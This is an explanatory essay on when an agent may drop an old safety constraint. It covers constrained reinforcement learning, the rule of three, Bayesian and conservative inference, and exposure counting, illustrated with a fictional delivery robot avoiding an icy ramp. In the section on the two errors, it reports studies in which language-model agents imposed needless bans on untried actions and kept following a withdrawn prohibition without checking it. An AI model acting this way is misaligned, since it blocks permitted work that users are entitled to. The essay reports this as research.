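# Why a record of no constraint violations is weak evidence that a hazard has disappeared

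## The question: when may an agent drop an old safety constraint?

A safety constraint is a rule or learned limit that keeps an agent away from something that can cause harm. The agent may be a robot, a factory control program, or a language model that runs tools on someone's behalf. Constraints often outlast the hazards that prompted them. For example, an agent may keep avoiding a road after the city has repaired it, or a part after the supplier has fixed the fault. Someone then has to decide whether the constraint is still worth keeping. The most readily available evidence is usually the record of past operation, such as months without an accident, but that record is often much weaker evidence than it seems.

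### A ramp that used to ice over

A hypothetical delivery robot carries groceries across a town. Its shortest route goes down a ramp under a leaking gutter, and in freezing weather the water turns to ice. The robot fell there several times during its first winter and learned to take a longer route, which adds four minutes to a trip. Its log now has no falls for the past year. The operator would like the robot to use the shorter route again, and wonders what that record shows about the ramp.

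The robot is fictional, but the setting is fairly ordinary. Jones (2026), in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that Coco Robotics' delivery robots spend roughly a week driving around a new city before a launch, mapping sidewalks, ramps to the road and obstacles such as poles and construction zones. A week of mapping in June would find a ramp like this one but not the ice.

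A *hazard* is a feature of the environment that can cause harm when the agent meets it. In the robot's case, it is the ramp that ices over. A hazard is *live* as long as it is present, even if no one has met it lately, so the ramp is a live hazard even in July while the gutter leaks. A *violation* is an occurrence of the harm the constraint guards against, whether or not it is recorded. For the robot, a violation is a fall. An *exposure* is an occasion when a live hazard could have caused a violation, which for the robot means a trip down the ramp in freezing weather. A *clean record* is a period of operation with no recorded violation.

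Safety engineers also distinguish hazard from exposure. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and treats exposure as one factor in the probability of harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* also lists the two separately, with the flood as the hazard and the houses on the flood plain as the exposure. The ISO/IEC guide ranks designs that eliminate a hazard above guards, because even good guards can fail. Mending the gutter would eliminate the ice, while the detour is only a guard. The operator's log would be equally clean in either case.

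### What the robot optimises

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state $s$ of its surroundings, takes an action $a$ and receives a number, the reward $r(s,a)$. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The robot's reward might be the number of deliveries it makes, minus a penalty for every minute on the road.

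The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out in detail. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) A CMDP has a second number besides reward, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a limit $d$ on how much of it the policy may run up:

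$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs that policy $\pi$ could produce, and $T$ is the number of steps. Many versions discount later steps, but a plain sum over one year is easier to read. If a fall has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, then $J_c$ is the expected number of falls in a year and $d$ is the number the operator will tolerate.

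A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the expected cost over many episodes below a threshold, so it does not rule out individual violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a process that must stay below a maximum temperature but could still overheat in a given episode. Where even one breach is unacceptable, as with a torque that would wreck a robot arm, engineers need a stricter constraint that holds at every step.

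So the log does not establish whether a policy satisfies the constraint. With $d = 1$, a robot whose policy satisfies the limit can still fall twice in a bad year. A clean year is also possible under a policy that breaks the limit. If falls come independently at an average of two a year, about one year in seven has none. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the expectation in $J_c$ is over the true dynamics of the world, which the agent does not know, so nobody can calculate $J_c$ from the log.

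One common training method relaxes the constraint on the strength of a clean record, automatically. It folds cost into reward as $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is in effect the price of a fall, and after each round it resets the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 400 minutes of delivery time per fall, and one icy trip in five ends in a fall. A trip down the ramp then carries an expected penalty of 80 minutes and saves four, so the robot goes round. Now $J_c$ is zero, the constraint has slack, and every update lowers $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ drops below 20 the expected penalty is under four minutes and the ramp looks attractive again. In a simulator this is harmless, even intended: new falls push the price back up, and under suitable conditions price and policy settle at the limit. On a real ramp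 the correction consists of real falls. (With $d = 0$ there is no slack, and the price stays where it is.)

### Three claims that people rest on a clean record

The operator might take the year without a recorded fall as support for any of these:

1. **Safe policy.** The robot is safe as it now behaves: its expected cost is at or below $d$.
2. **Small violation probability.** If the hazard is live, a trip down the ramp in freezing weather would still seldom end in a fall.
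3. **Hazard gone.** Someone has mended the gutter and the ramp no longer ices over.

Two quantities separate them. The *exposure rate* $e$ is the share of steps that are exposures under a given policy. The *violation probability* $q$ is the chance of a violation at one exposure if the hazard is live. It depends on the agent as well as on the ice; *I Move Therefore I Learn* (2025), a study of outdoor robots, notes that a four-legged machine might cross grass that stops a wheeled one. Counting only falls on the ramp, the expected number in $T$ steps is

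$$J_c = T \times e \times q.$$

Suppose the robot makes 3,000 trips a year, and treat each trip as one step. On the short route, 120 of those trips would go down the ramp in freezing weather, so $e = 0.04$. With $q$ still at 0.2, the short route produces $3{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.2 = 24$ expected falls a year. The robot's present policy is a *cautious policy*, one that obeys the constraint and so seldom or never meets the hazard. Its exposure rate and expected number of falls are both zero, and would be even if $q$ were 0.9. The safe-policy claim therefore holds even though $q$ is large and the gutter is dripping.

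In this field's formal definition of safety, Kushwaha and colleagues define a feasible set, $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$, as the policies whose expected costs stay within their limits. Safety in this sense is a property of policies, not of physical features such as ramps and gutters. Only the detour is in the set, but the operator proposes to use a year of taking it as grounds for switching to the short route. Everyday speech obscures this switch, which may be why the ISO/IEC guide advises against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective where it adds no useful information. The public tends to take the word to mean protection from all hazards.

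The switch also changes the *context*, meaning the conditions under which the record arose, including the environment and the agent's own policy. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) models the environmental part of the context by letting the CMDP's rewards, costs and dynamics depend on a changing context variable. The same limit $d$ can then require different behaviour in January and in June.

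The operator can reasonably accept a hazard that still exists if $q$ is small enough. If a fall means losing 400 minutes to repairs and spoiled groceries, a trip that saves four minutes is worth the risk whenever $q$ is below 1%. But by the rule of three, showing that $q$ is that small takes about 300 exposures without a fall, and the robot has had no exposures in its clean year.

### Four ways to get the same log

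A year without a recorded fall has four possible explanations, and they differ in which of the claims come out true.

| Explanation | At the ramp | Safe policy? | Small $q$? | Hazard gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is gone | A builder mended the gutter | Yes, as far as the ramp goes | Nothing left to slip on | Yes |
| It is live but violations are rare | The robot crosses the ice and almost always stays upright | Yes, if expected falls stay within $d$ | Yes | No |
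| The agent never met it | The robot goes round | Yes | Unknown | No |
| The log missed violations | The robot falls and rights itself, and the log counts only falls that need a rescue | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The constraint is pointless only if the gutter has been mended. But if the robot has been going around the ramp, its log is most likely clean because it never met the ice, whether or not anyone has mended the gutter. Even using the ramp doesn't guarantee exposure to ice. If the operator reopened the ramp for the summer, the robot might log hundreds of harmless trips by October without ever encountering any.

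An agent that avoids something after a bad experience also loses the chance to correct a mistaken belief about it, which researchers call the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the theory to agents that try the disappointing option less often rather than avoiding it entirely. The mapping method in *I Move Therefore I Learn* also depends by design on what the robot has tried. It treats ground as passable once the robot has driven on it, so a lawn beside the path counts as passable only after the robot has crossed some grass. Such a robot could go around the ramp for ten years without improving its map of the ramp.

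### The two errors

*Relaxing* a constraint means loosening or dropping it so that the agent may act where the constraint used to forbid it. The operator can relax a constraint too early or keep it too long. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, says that fixed constraints can become unsafe or overly conservative in a changing world.

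Dropping the constraint while the hazard remains causes harm. With the figures above, 24 falls at 400 minutes each lose 160 hours a winter, while the short route saves four minutes 120 times, or eight hours. The operator should therefore want to be more than 95% sure that the gutter is mended before sending the robot back down in freezing weather. Some harms can't be measured in minutes. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, give the example of a rover on Mars, where damage to the vehicle could jeopardise the whole mission.

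Keeping an obsolete constraint wastes reward. The grocery robot loses eight hours a winter, which is tolerable. In other settings, the constraint prevents the agent from doing its job. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that too strong an incentive to avoid risk can yield a policy that never reaches its goal. Language-model agents can also impose needless bans on themselves. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play text games with hidden rules, including a game that involves combining ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, one agent added a rule to its own instructions against many combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked.

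Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, measured how language models act when a ban has lapsed and they could find that out. The models inherited six one-line memories and could look up the source records behind two of them. One memory reported that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention, and prohibited its reuse. In the main run, the models checked the source of that memory in only 20.1% of episodes. Where a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, their decisions still followed it in 116 of 150 episodes. When the experimenter made them use one of the two look-ups on the relevant record, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models were therefore willing to drop the ban, but they usually didn't check whether it still applied. The scenario is artificial, and it is easier than the ramp in one respect, because there was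 a written withdrawal to find.

Relaxing a constraint too early eventually leads to falls, but an unnecessary detour never appears in the log as a mistake, so an agent can keep taking it indefinitely. This is a fair argument against keeping every constraint forever, and it has led some researchers to propose that old beliefs should fade. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that an agent that wrongly concludes an approach always fails will never test it again. Its remedies include letting confidence decay when no confirming evidence arrives and setting expiry dates for conclusions that nobody has validated.

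That seems sensible for a mistaken belief about which approach works, but it is dangerous for a safety constraint, because a constraint that works prevents the events that would show it is still needed. The more strictly the robot kept off the ramp, the less fresh evidence of ice it would have, and the sooner its belief in the ice would expire. The survey's other suggestions, checking a belief against ground truth and deliberately challenging it, do not have this flaw, since someone could go and look at the gutter.

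## The arithmetic of zero violations

The operator could send the robot down the ramp on freezing days and count the falls instead of having someone look at the gutter. How many trips without a fall should it take to change the operator's mind? The answer is simplest if we generously assume that every trip exposes the robot to the hazard, the trips are independent, and the log records every fall. Real records often fail to meet one of these assumptions, which makes them weaker evidence than the number of trips suggests.

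### The rule of three

If $q$ is the chance of a fall on one icy trip, the chance of $n$ trips in a row without a fall is $(1-q)^n$. In its first winter the robot fell on about one icy trip in five. If the ramp were still that bad, the chance of fourteen trips in a row without a fall would be only $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%. Two cold weeks could therefore more or less settle whether the ramp is as dangerous as it used to be.

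Ruling out a smaller $q$ takes much longer. To see how much, fix $n$ and look for the value of $q$ at which a clean record becomes implausible, by convention a chance of 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. When $q$ is small, $\ln(1-q)$ is very nearly $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The $q$ it gives is the *95% upper bound*, the highest violation probability at which a record with no violations would occur at least 5% of the time. After 300 clean exposures the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. For short records, the rule slightly overstates the bound. After ten clean trips the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. After thirty, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%.

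The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. The multiplier is 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99%, and 6.9 for 99.9%. The table shows how many clean exposures it takes to bring the upper bound down to a given $q$.

| Violation probability to rule out | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
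| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes a bit more than twice the record. The required record depends much more on how rare the hazard is. The ramp is worth using if $q$ is below 1%, and with 120 icy trips a winter, the robot would need two and a half winters without a fall to show that.

If a hazard is still present and has a $q = 1/1{,}000$ chance of causing a violation at each exposure, 1,000 exposures will produce no violations 37% of the time, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. With 2,000 exposures, this will happen 14% of the time.

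Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule in medicine with a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback revisit in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A first report on a new agent finds no such reaction in 167 patients. By the rule, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the standard agent. If the two agents were equally risky, a report on 167 patients would still find no serious reactions 78% of the time. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show, with 95% confidence, that the new agent is no worse.

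Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly in the 1990s, and some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told them to keep $3/n$ in mind as the "maximum risk" whenever the number of operations, $n$, is above 30. "Maximum" is slightly too strong, because a higher risk can also produce a record with no events, though it does so less than 5% of the time.

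In 1997 Jovanovic and Levy reached nearly the same number by a different method. They treated every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and worked out that after $n$ clean trials there is a 95% probability that $q$ lies below about $3/(n+1)$. For the 167 patients, this changes the bound by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### What the 95% refers to

Jovanovic and Levy's 95% is a probability that $q$ is low. The 95% in the original rule has a different meaning, although the two bounds are almost equal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that, in the classical sense, if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This does not give the probability that a hazard is still live after a clean record, which is what the operator wants to know.

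Experts also confuse a confidence level with the probability that a claim is true. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) explains a 95% confidence level to engineers as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claimed property holds.

Suppose 100 ramps sit under gutters that leaked. Builders have mended the gutters above ten of them, and on the other ninety a trip in freezing weather ends in a fall 1% of the time. A robot makes 300 trips down each ramp in freezing weather. All ten ramps with mended gutters yield clean records, and so do four or five of the others, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. Nearly a third of the fourteen or so ramps with clean records therefore still ice over, yet each of those records would support the same 95% bound.

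The bound also can't show that a hazard has gone, only that $q$ is small, because $3/n$ is above zero for every $n$. To support the third claim, that the hazard has gone, the operator needs a calculation that includes this as a possible answer.

### The probability that the hazard has gone

Bayesian statistics supplies one. It starts from a *prior*, a statement of how probable each possibility was before the evidence came in, and uses the evidence to revise it. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the hazard has gone. If it has gone, a clean record is certain. If it is live, a clean record has probability $(1-q)^n$. Bayes' theorem then gives

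$$P(\text{gone} \mid n \text{ clean exposures}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-q)^n}.$$

Suppose a neighbour thinks a builder came by in the autumn, and the operator puts the chance that the gutter was mended at 50%. With $q = 0.01$ and 300 clean icy trips, the probability that the hazard is gone rises to 0.95. If the operator had started at 10%, as with the hundred ramps, the same 300 trips would raise it only to 0.69, and reaching 0.95 would take 512 trips in total.

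The formula's weak point is that it requires a value for $q$. The table gives the probability that the hazard has disappeared, given 300 exposures without a violation.

| Prior probability that it has gone | If live, $q$ = 1 in 100 | If live, $q$ = 1 in 1,000 | If live, $q$ = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 13% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 57% | 51% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, the record has hardly changed anyone's estimate. The operator can't take $q$ from the robot's earlier falls, which happened on one icy trip in five, because they came before the builder's repair. A poor repair could have left a slow drip and a thin patch of ice that makes the robot fall on one trip in a thousand. Three hundred trips without a fall almost completely rule out that the ramp is as dangerous as before, but they barely distinguish a mended gutter from a slow drip.

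Software engineers face the same difficulty when they try to show that a program has no dangerous faults. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) describe earlier methods that inferred correctness from failure-free testing. These methods assume that any fault would cause failure with at least some minimum probability, but Strigini and Povyakalo point out that engineers usually can't demonstrate such a minimum. Without one, $q$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the formula just returns $\pi$.

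The slow drip hardly matters for the grocery robot, since one fall in a thousand trips is well below the 1% at which the ramp becomes worthwhile. But whether a hazard is gone or only very rare matters a great deal when one violation would be a disaster and the agent will meet the hazard millions of times.

Some priors rule out the conclusion from the start. Jovanovic and Levy's starting point spreads the probability evenly over all values of $q$, which leaves none on the single value $q = 0$. Bayes' theorem only rescales prior probabilities, and zero rescaled is still zero. An operator who started from that prior could watch a billion clean trips and still give no probability at all to a mended gutter. The forecasts suffer as well. Under the even prior, after $n$ clean exposures the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

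$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 300 clean trips, this gives a 50% chance that the next 300 will also be clean and a 9% chance that the next 3,000 will be. The chance falls towards zero as $m$ grows, because the prior assigns zero probability to a violation rate of exactly zero.

If "gone" has some positive probability $\pi$, however, the chance of never seeing a violation is at least $\pi$, however long the operation lasts. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act) in its lifetime. Engineers who want to be 90% sure that it will handle all of them could try to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. Or they could establish a 90% probability that it has no relevant fault, which gives at least the same assurance.

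Strigini and Povyakalo also showed how to forecast future violations without knowing $q$, though their method doesn't settle whether the hazard has gone. If half the prior weight is on "gone" and $q$ takes whatever value makes the forecast worst, the chance that a clean record of any length will be followed by an equally long clean stretch is still above 80%. For a record of 300 trips, the worst value of $q$ is about 0.3%, because a much larger $q$ would probably have caused a fall already and a much smaller one would probably cause none in the next 300. The guaranteed chance falls as the forecast covers more trips, and over an unlimited future it drops back to the 50% the operator began with.

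### Where the prior comes from

The result therefore depends heavily on numbers that someone has to choose before the first trip. Winkler and colleagues think it is a mistake to use a "noninformative" prior, such as the even spread, when the record contains no events, though statisticians often do so because it looks objective and errs on the side of caution. Several priors are considered noninformative, and for the 167 patients the upper bound on the risk ranges from practically zero to 1.8%, depending on which one the analyst picks. With only ten patients, it can be as high as 24%. All of these priors also put half their weight on a risk above 50%, which no radiologist would believe of a contrast agent.

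Winkler and colleagues also object that a cautious estimate can make a serious illness look less likely, as it did in the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms. A cautious analyst would take the upper bound, 3/13,000, as the false-alarm rate. But a high false-alarm rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness, and the chance that Casey was ill came out below 2%. Using what they and the medical experts knew about the test, Winkler and colleagues put it at 5.3%. They would rather the analyst be candid, writing down everything known about $q$ as a full prior and carrying the full result into the decision.

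For the new contrast agent, they suppose that a radiologist expects the risk to be about the same as the old agent's, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. They fit a beta distribution to those two judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound on the risk falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

That is a big reduction to get from two rough judgements and a small study, and most of it comes from the curve. The fitted beta distribution gives roughly a two-in-three chance that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, before any patient has received it. The radiologist never said this; it results from the curve's shape near zero, which can't be checked against a clean record.

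Researchers at City St George's, University of London, have for years been developing *conservative Bayesian inference* to address this problem. Zhao and colleagues argue that an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior but can often justify part of one, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". Infinitely many complete priors fit a statement like that, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer to the assessor's question.

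The prior that looks most pessimistic is often not the least favourable one. Suppose the operator assumes that an unrepaired ramp would topple the robot on almost every trip. One clean trip would then nearly prove that the ramp had been mended. Strigini and Povyakalo warn about this effect, and Zhao and colleagues show that a prior that is the worst case for one question can give falsely optimistic answers to another. They would agree with Winkler's group that caution backfires when it is applied carelessly. Their remedy is to prove which prior is the worst for each question separately.

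This kind of caution greatly increases the number of clean demands required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many clean demands an assessor needs to see before giving a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. With the even prior, the answer is 4,602. When they keep only the probabilities that prior gives to three ranges of $q$, and let the rest be as unfavourable as possible, the answer rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The difference comes from the detailed shape of the even prior, which nobody had defended.

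The method gives a discouraging result when applied to the claim that the hazard has gone. Suppose the operator assigns a 50% probability to the gutter having been mended, 10% to a drip so slow that it might almost never cause a fall, and 40% to something worse. A long clean record can bring the probability of something worse close to zero, but in the worst case it provides no evidence against the slow drip. From the record alone, the operator can therefore never show that the probability that the hazard has gone exceeds 0.5/0.6, or 83%. To get further, the operator needs evidence about the slow drip itself, which more trips won't provide.

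The conservative camp has the better case when the decision is whether to relax a constraint. Casey's example works because her parents could be harmed both by overestimating the risk and by underestimating it. With the ramp, relaxing too early costs twenty times as much as waiting, so the operator has reason to err on the side of waiting. Candour is still needed for the parts of the prior that somebody can justify. No prior can restore detail that the log left out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when a log counts a vehicle monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even deliberately conservative use of the log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

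### Hazards that must almost never strike

A few hundred exposures are enough for the ramp because a fall wastes only 400 minutes. Where people could die, the tolerable $q$ is far smaller, and the record has to be proportionally longer.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight-control system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. By the rule of three, a failure-free record would have to be three times as long to support the requirement with 95% confidence.

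The strength of the evidence depends on the number of exposures, and hours are only a stand-in for that number. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received one input a month in service and testers could feed it ten a second, they could reach the same standard in 16 days. A flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second in service, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

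Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer with no useful prior knowledge who has seen a system run for $t$ hours without a failure should expect a 50:50 chance of another $t$ hours without one. This observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system even odds of running for another billion.

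Then they ask what prior would let an observer believe there is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after watching only a thousand hours without failure. In their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 46% or more before the test began, and the thousand hours raise it to 50%. Similarly, a manager who becomes convinced after one quiet year that a severe hazard has gone must base nearly all of that conviction on something other than the year.

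Industrial standards set less extreme targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, and Ladkin lists the hours of failure-free operation that each would require. The last column converts those hours into years for a single unit running continuously.

| Level | Tolerable chance of failure per hour | Clean hours for 95% | Clean hours for 99% | Years for one unit (95%) |
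|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

Equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, needs from 30 demands without a failure at the lowest level to 30,000 at the highest, again at 95% confidence. Ladkin adds that the standard sets these targets for whole safety functions and sets no explicit numerical target for the software inside them.

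In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and found that it still held. They were annoyed that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, below which nobody could demonstrate a failure rate. The rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for. By then cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the results of such tests are in doubt if the simulation may not be faithful. Littlewood and Strigini also said they would now give more weight to the probability that a system is perfect, which is $\pi$ for the ramp.

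### Death-free miles

A large fleet can shorten the wait. Ten thousand units running around the clock would accumulate the 300 million hours needed for level 4 in under three and a half years. Driverless cars are the best-known example of a similar approach.

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven, whoever was at fault. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same number. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the RAND study behind the 275-million-mile figure, concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to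 drive far enough, so test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, one fleet has covered the distance, mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October.

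Passing 275 million miles shows that the cars are no deadlier than the average American driver only if nobody died in a crash along the way. A single death raises the multiplier from 3.0 to 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles. To show that the cars are ten times safer, the fleet would need 2.75 billion miles without a death, which would take about twelve more years at 50 million miles a quarter.

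Injuries are far more common than deaths, so we can detect a change in their rate much sooner. Waymo (2026) estimates from its first 270 million miles that at least 841 people avoided injuries. That is good evidence about ordinary crashes, but it is evidence about deaths only to the extent that injury and death rates rise and fall together.

Zhao and colleagues reran the 275-million-mile calculation with conservative Bayesian inference, assuming the developer's goal was a car a hundred times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% confident before any road testing that the car meets that goal needs only 69 million death-free miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who gives the goal a 10% chance needs 476 million. If Waymo's 300 million miles were free of deaths, they would be enough for the first assessor but not for the second.

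## Why avoiding a hazard leaves no evidence about it

The rule of three requires a count of exposures, but logs usually record something easier to count, such as trips, hours or miles. This matters little for a fleet of taxis, since nearly every mile in traffic carries some risk of a crash. But a robot that goes round the ramp has hardly any exposures, however many trips it makes.

### Counting exposures instead of steps

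The correction is to multiply the number of steps by the exposure rate, so that $n = T \times e$.

Suppose the operator also runs a fleet in a colder town that has made 100,000 trips without a fall. The robots there avoid a ramp under another leaking gutter. On about one trip in 10,000, roadworks close the detour and a robot has to use the ramp in freezing weather. If each trip is one step, the record contains about 10 exposures. After ten exposures without a fall, the 95% upper bound on $q$ is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or 26%. The grocery robot fell on 20% of its icy trips in its first winter, so the 100,000 trips can't rule out that this ramp is just as dangerous.

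The same log does support a bound of 3 falls per 100,000 trips, by the rule of three. That figure is correct, but only for robots that keep taking the detour. Suppose the operator drops the constraint and one trip in ten now goes down the ramp in freezing weather. The record then permits a violation rate of $0.1 \times 0.26$, or about 2.6 falls per 100 trips. In general, relaxing a constraint multiplies the bound by the ratio of the new exposure rate to the old one:

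$$\text{bound per step after relaxing} \approx \frac{3}{T} \times \frac{e_{\text{new}}}{e_{\text{old}}}$$

For this fleet the ratio is 1,000. (The approximation gives 3 falls per 100 trips instead of 2.6, since ten exposures make a short record.)

The table holds the number of clean trips at 100,000 and varies how often the robots encountered the ice during them. The last column is based on even prior odds that the hazard has gone, and a 1% chance of a fall on each exposure if it hasn't.

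| Old exposure rate | Exposures | 95% upper bound on $q$ | Falls per 100 trips still possible if $e$ rises to 1/10 | Probability that the hazard has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.03 | over 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3% | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 26% | 2.6 | 0.525 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.503 |
| Never | 0 | 100% | 10 | 0.5 |

At one exposure per 10,000 trips, the fleet would need about 3 million trips to lower the bound on $q$ to 1%. Robots that used the ramp freely would need about 3,000 trips, if none of them fell.

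*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) models an underwater vehicle that searches for a valve panel and sometimes strays into muddy water, where each step carries a small probability $x$ of catastrophic failure. The likelihood of a clean record is $(1-x)^n$, where $n$ counts only the steps the vehicle takes from the muddy state. The policy's choice of search speed affects how fast $n$ grows, because the vehicle enters muddy water on 20% of its search steps at one speed and 10% at the other.

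They start with 90% confidence that muddy water never causes a catastrophic failure, and use conservative Bayesian inference for the remaining 10%. After 49 simulated missions without such a failure, their estimate of $x$ is 3.2 in 100,000. If the vehicle had never entered muddy water, the same method would give 10% after any number of missions, because the worst-case prior puts the remaining 10% on certain failure. The count also relies on the vehicle recognising mud, because the vehicle logs steps through mud that a sensor misses as ordinary searching.

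### A record that both hypotheses predict

The Bayesian formula gives an equally weak result for the fleet. With a prior of 0.5 and $q = 0.01$, the probability that the hazard has disappeared rises to 0.525 after ten clean exposures and stays at 0.5 with no exposures. An operator who mistakenly entered 100,000 trips instead of 10 exposures would get a probability indistinguishable from 1.

The *likelihood ratio* explains this. It is the probability of the record if the hazard has gone, divided by its probability if the hazard is live:

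$$\frac{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{gone})}{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{live})} = \frac{1}{(1-q)^n}$$

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A robot that always goes round the ramp will have no falls there, whether the gutter is mended or still dripping. A log with no falls on the ramp is therefore certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the operator's belief should not change. This holds for every value of $q$ and every length of record.

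When the robot occasionally meets the hazard, the ratio is roughly $\exp(T \times e \times q)$. The exponent is $J_c$, the expected number of falls if the hazard is live, so a clean record is stronger evidence when the policy would have risked more falls. To go from even odds to a 95% probability that the hazard is gone, the operator needs a ratio of 19, which requires a policy that would have caused about three falls on average if the hazard were live.

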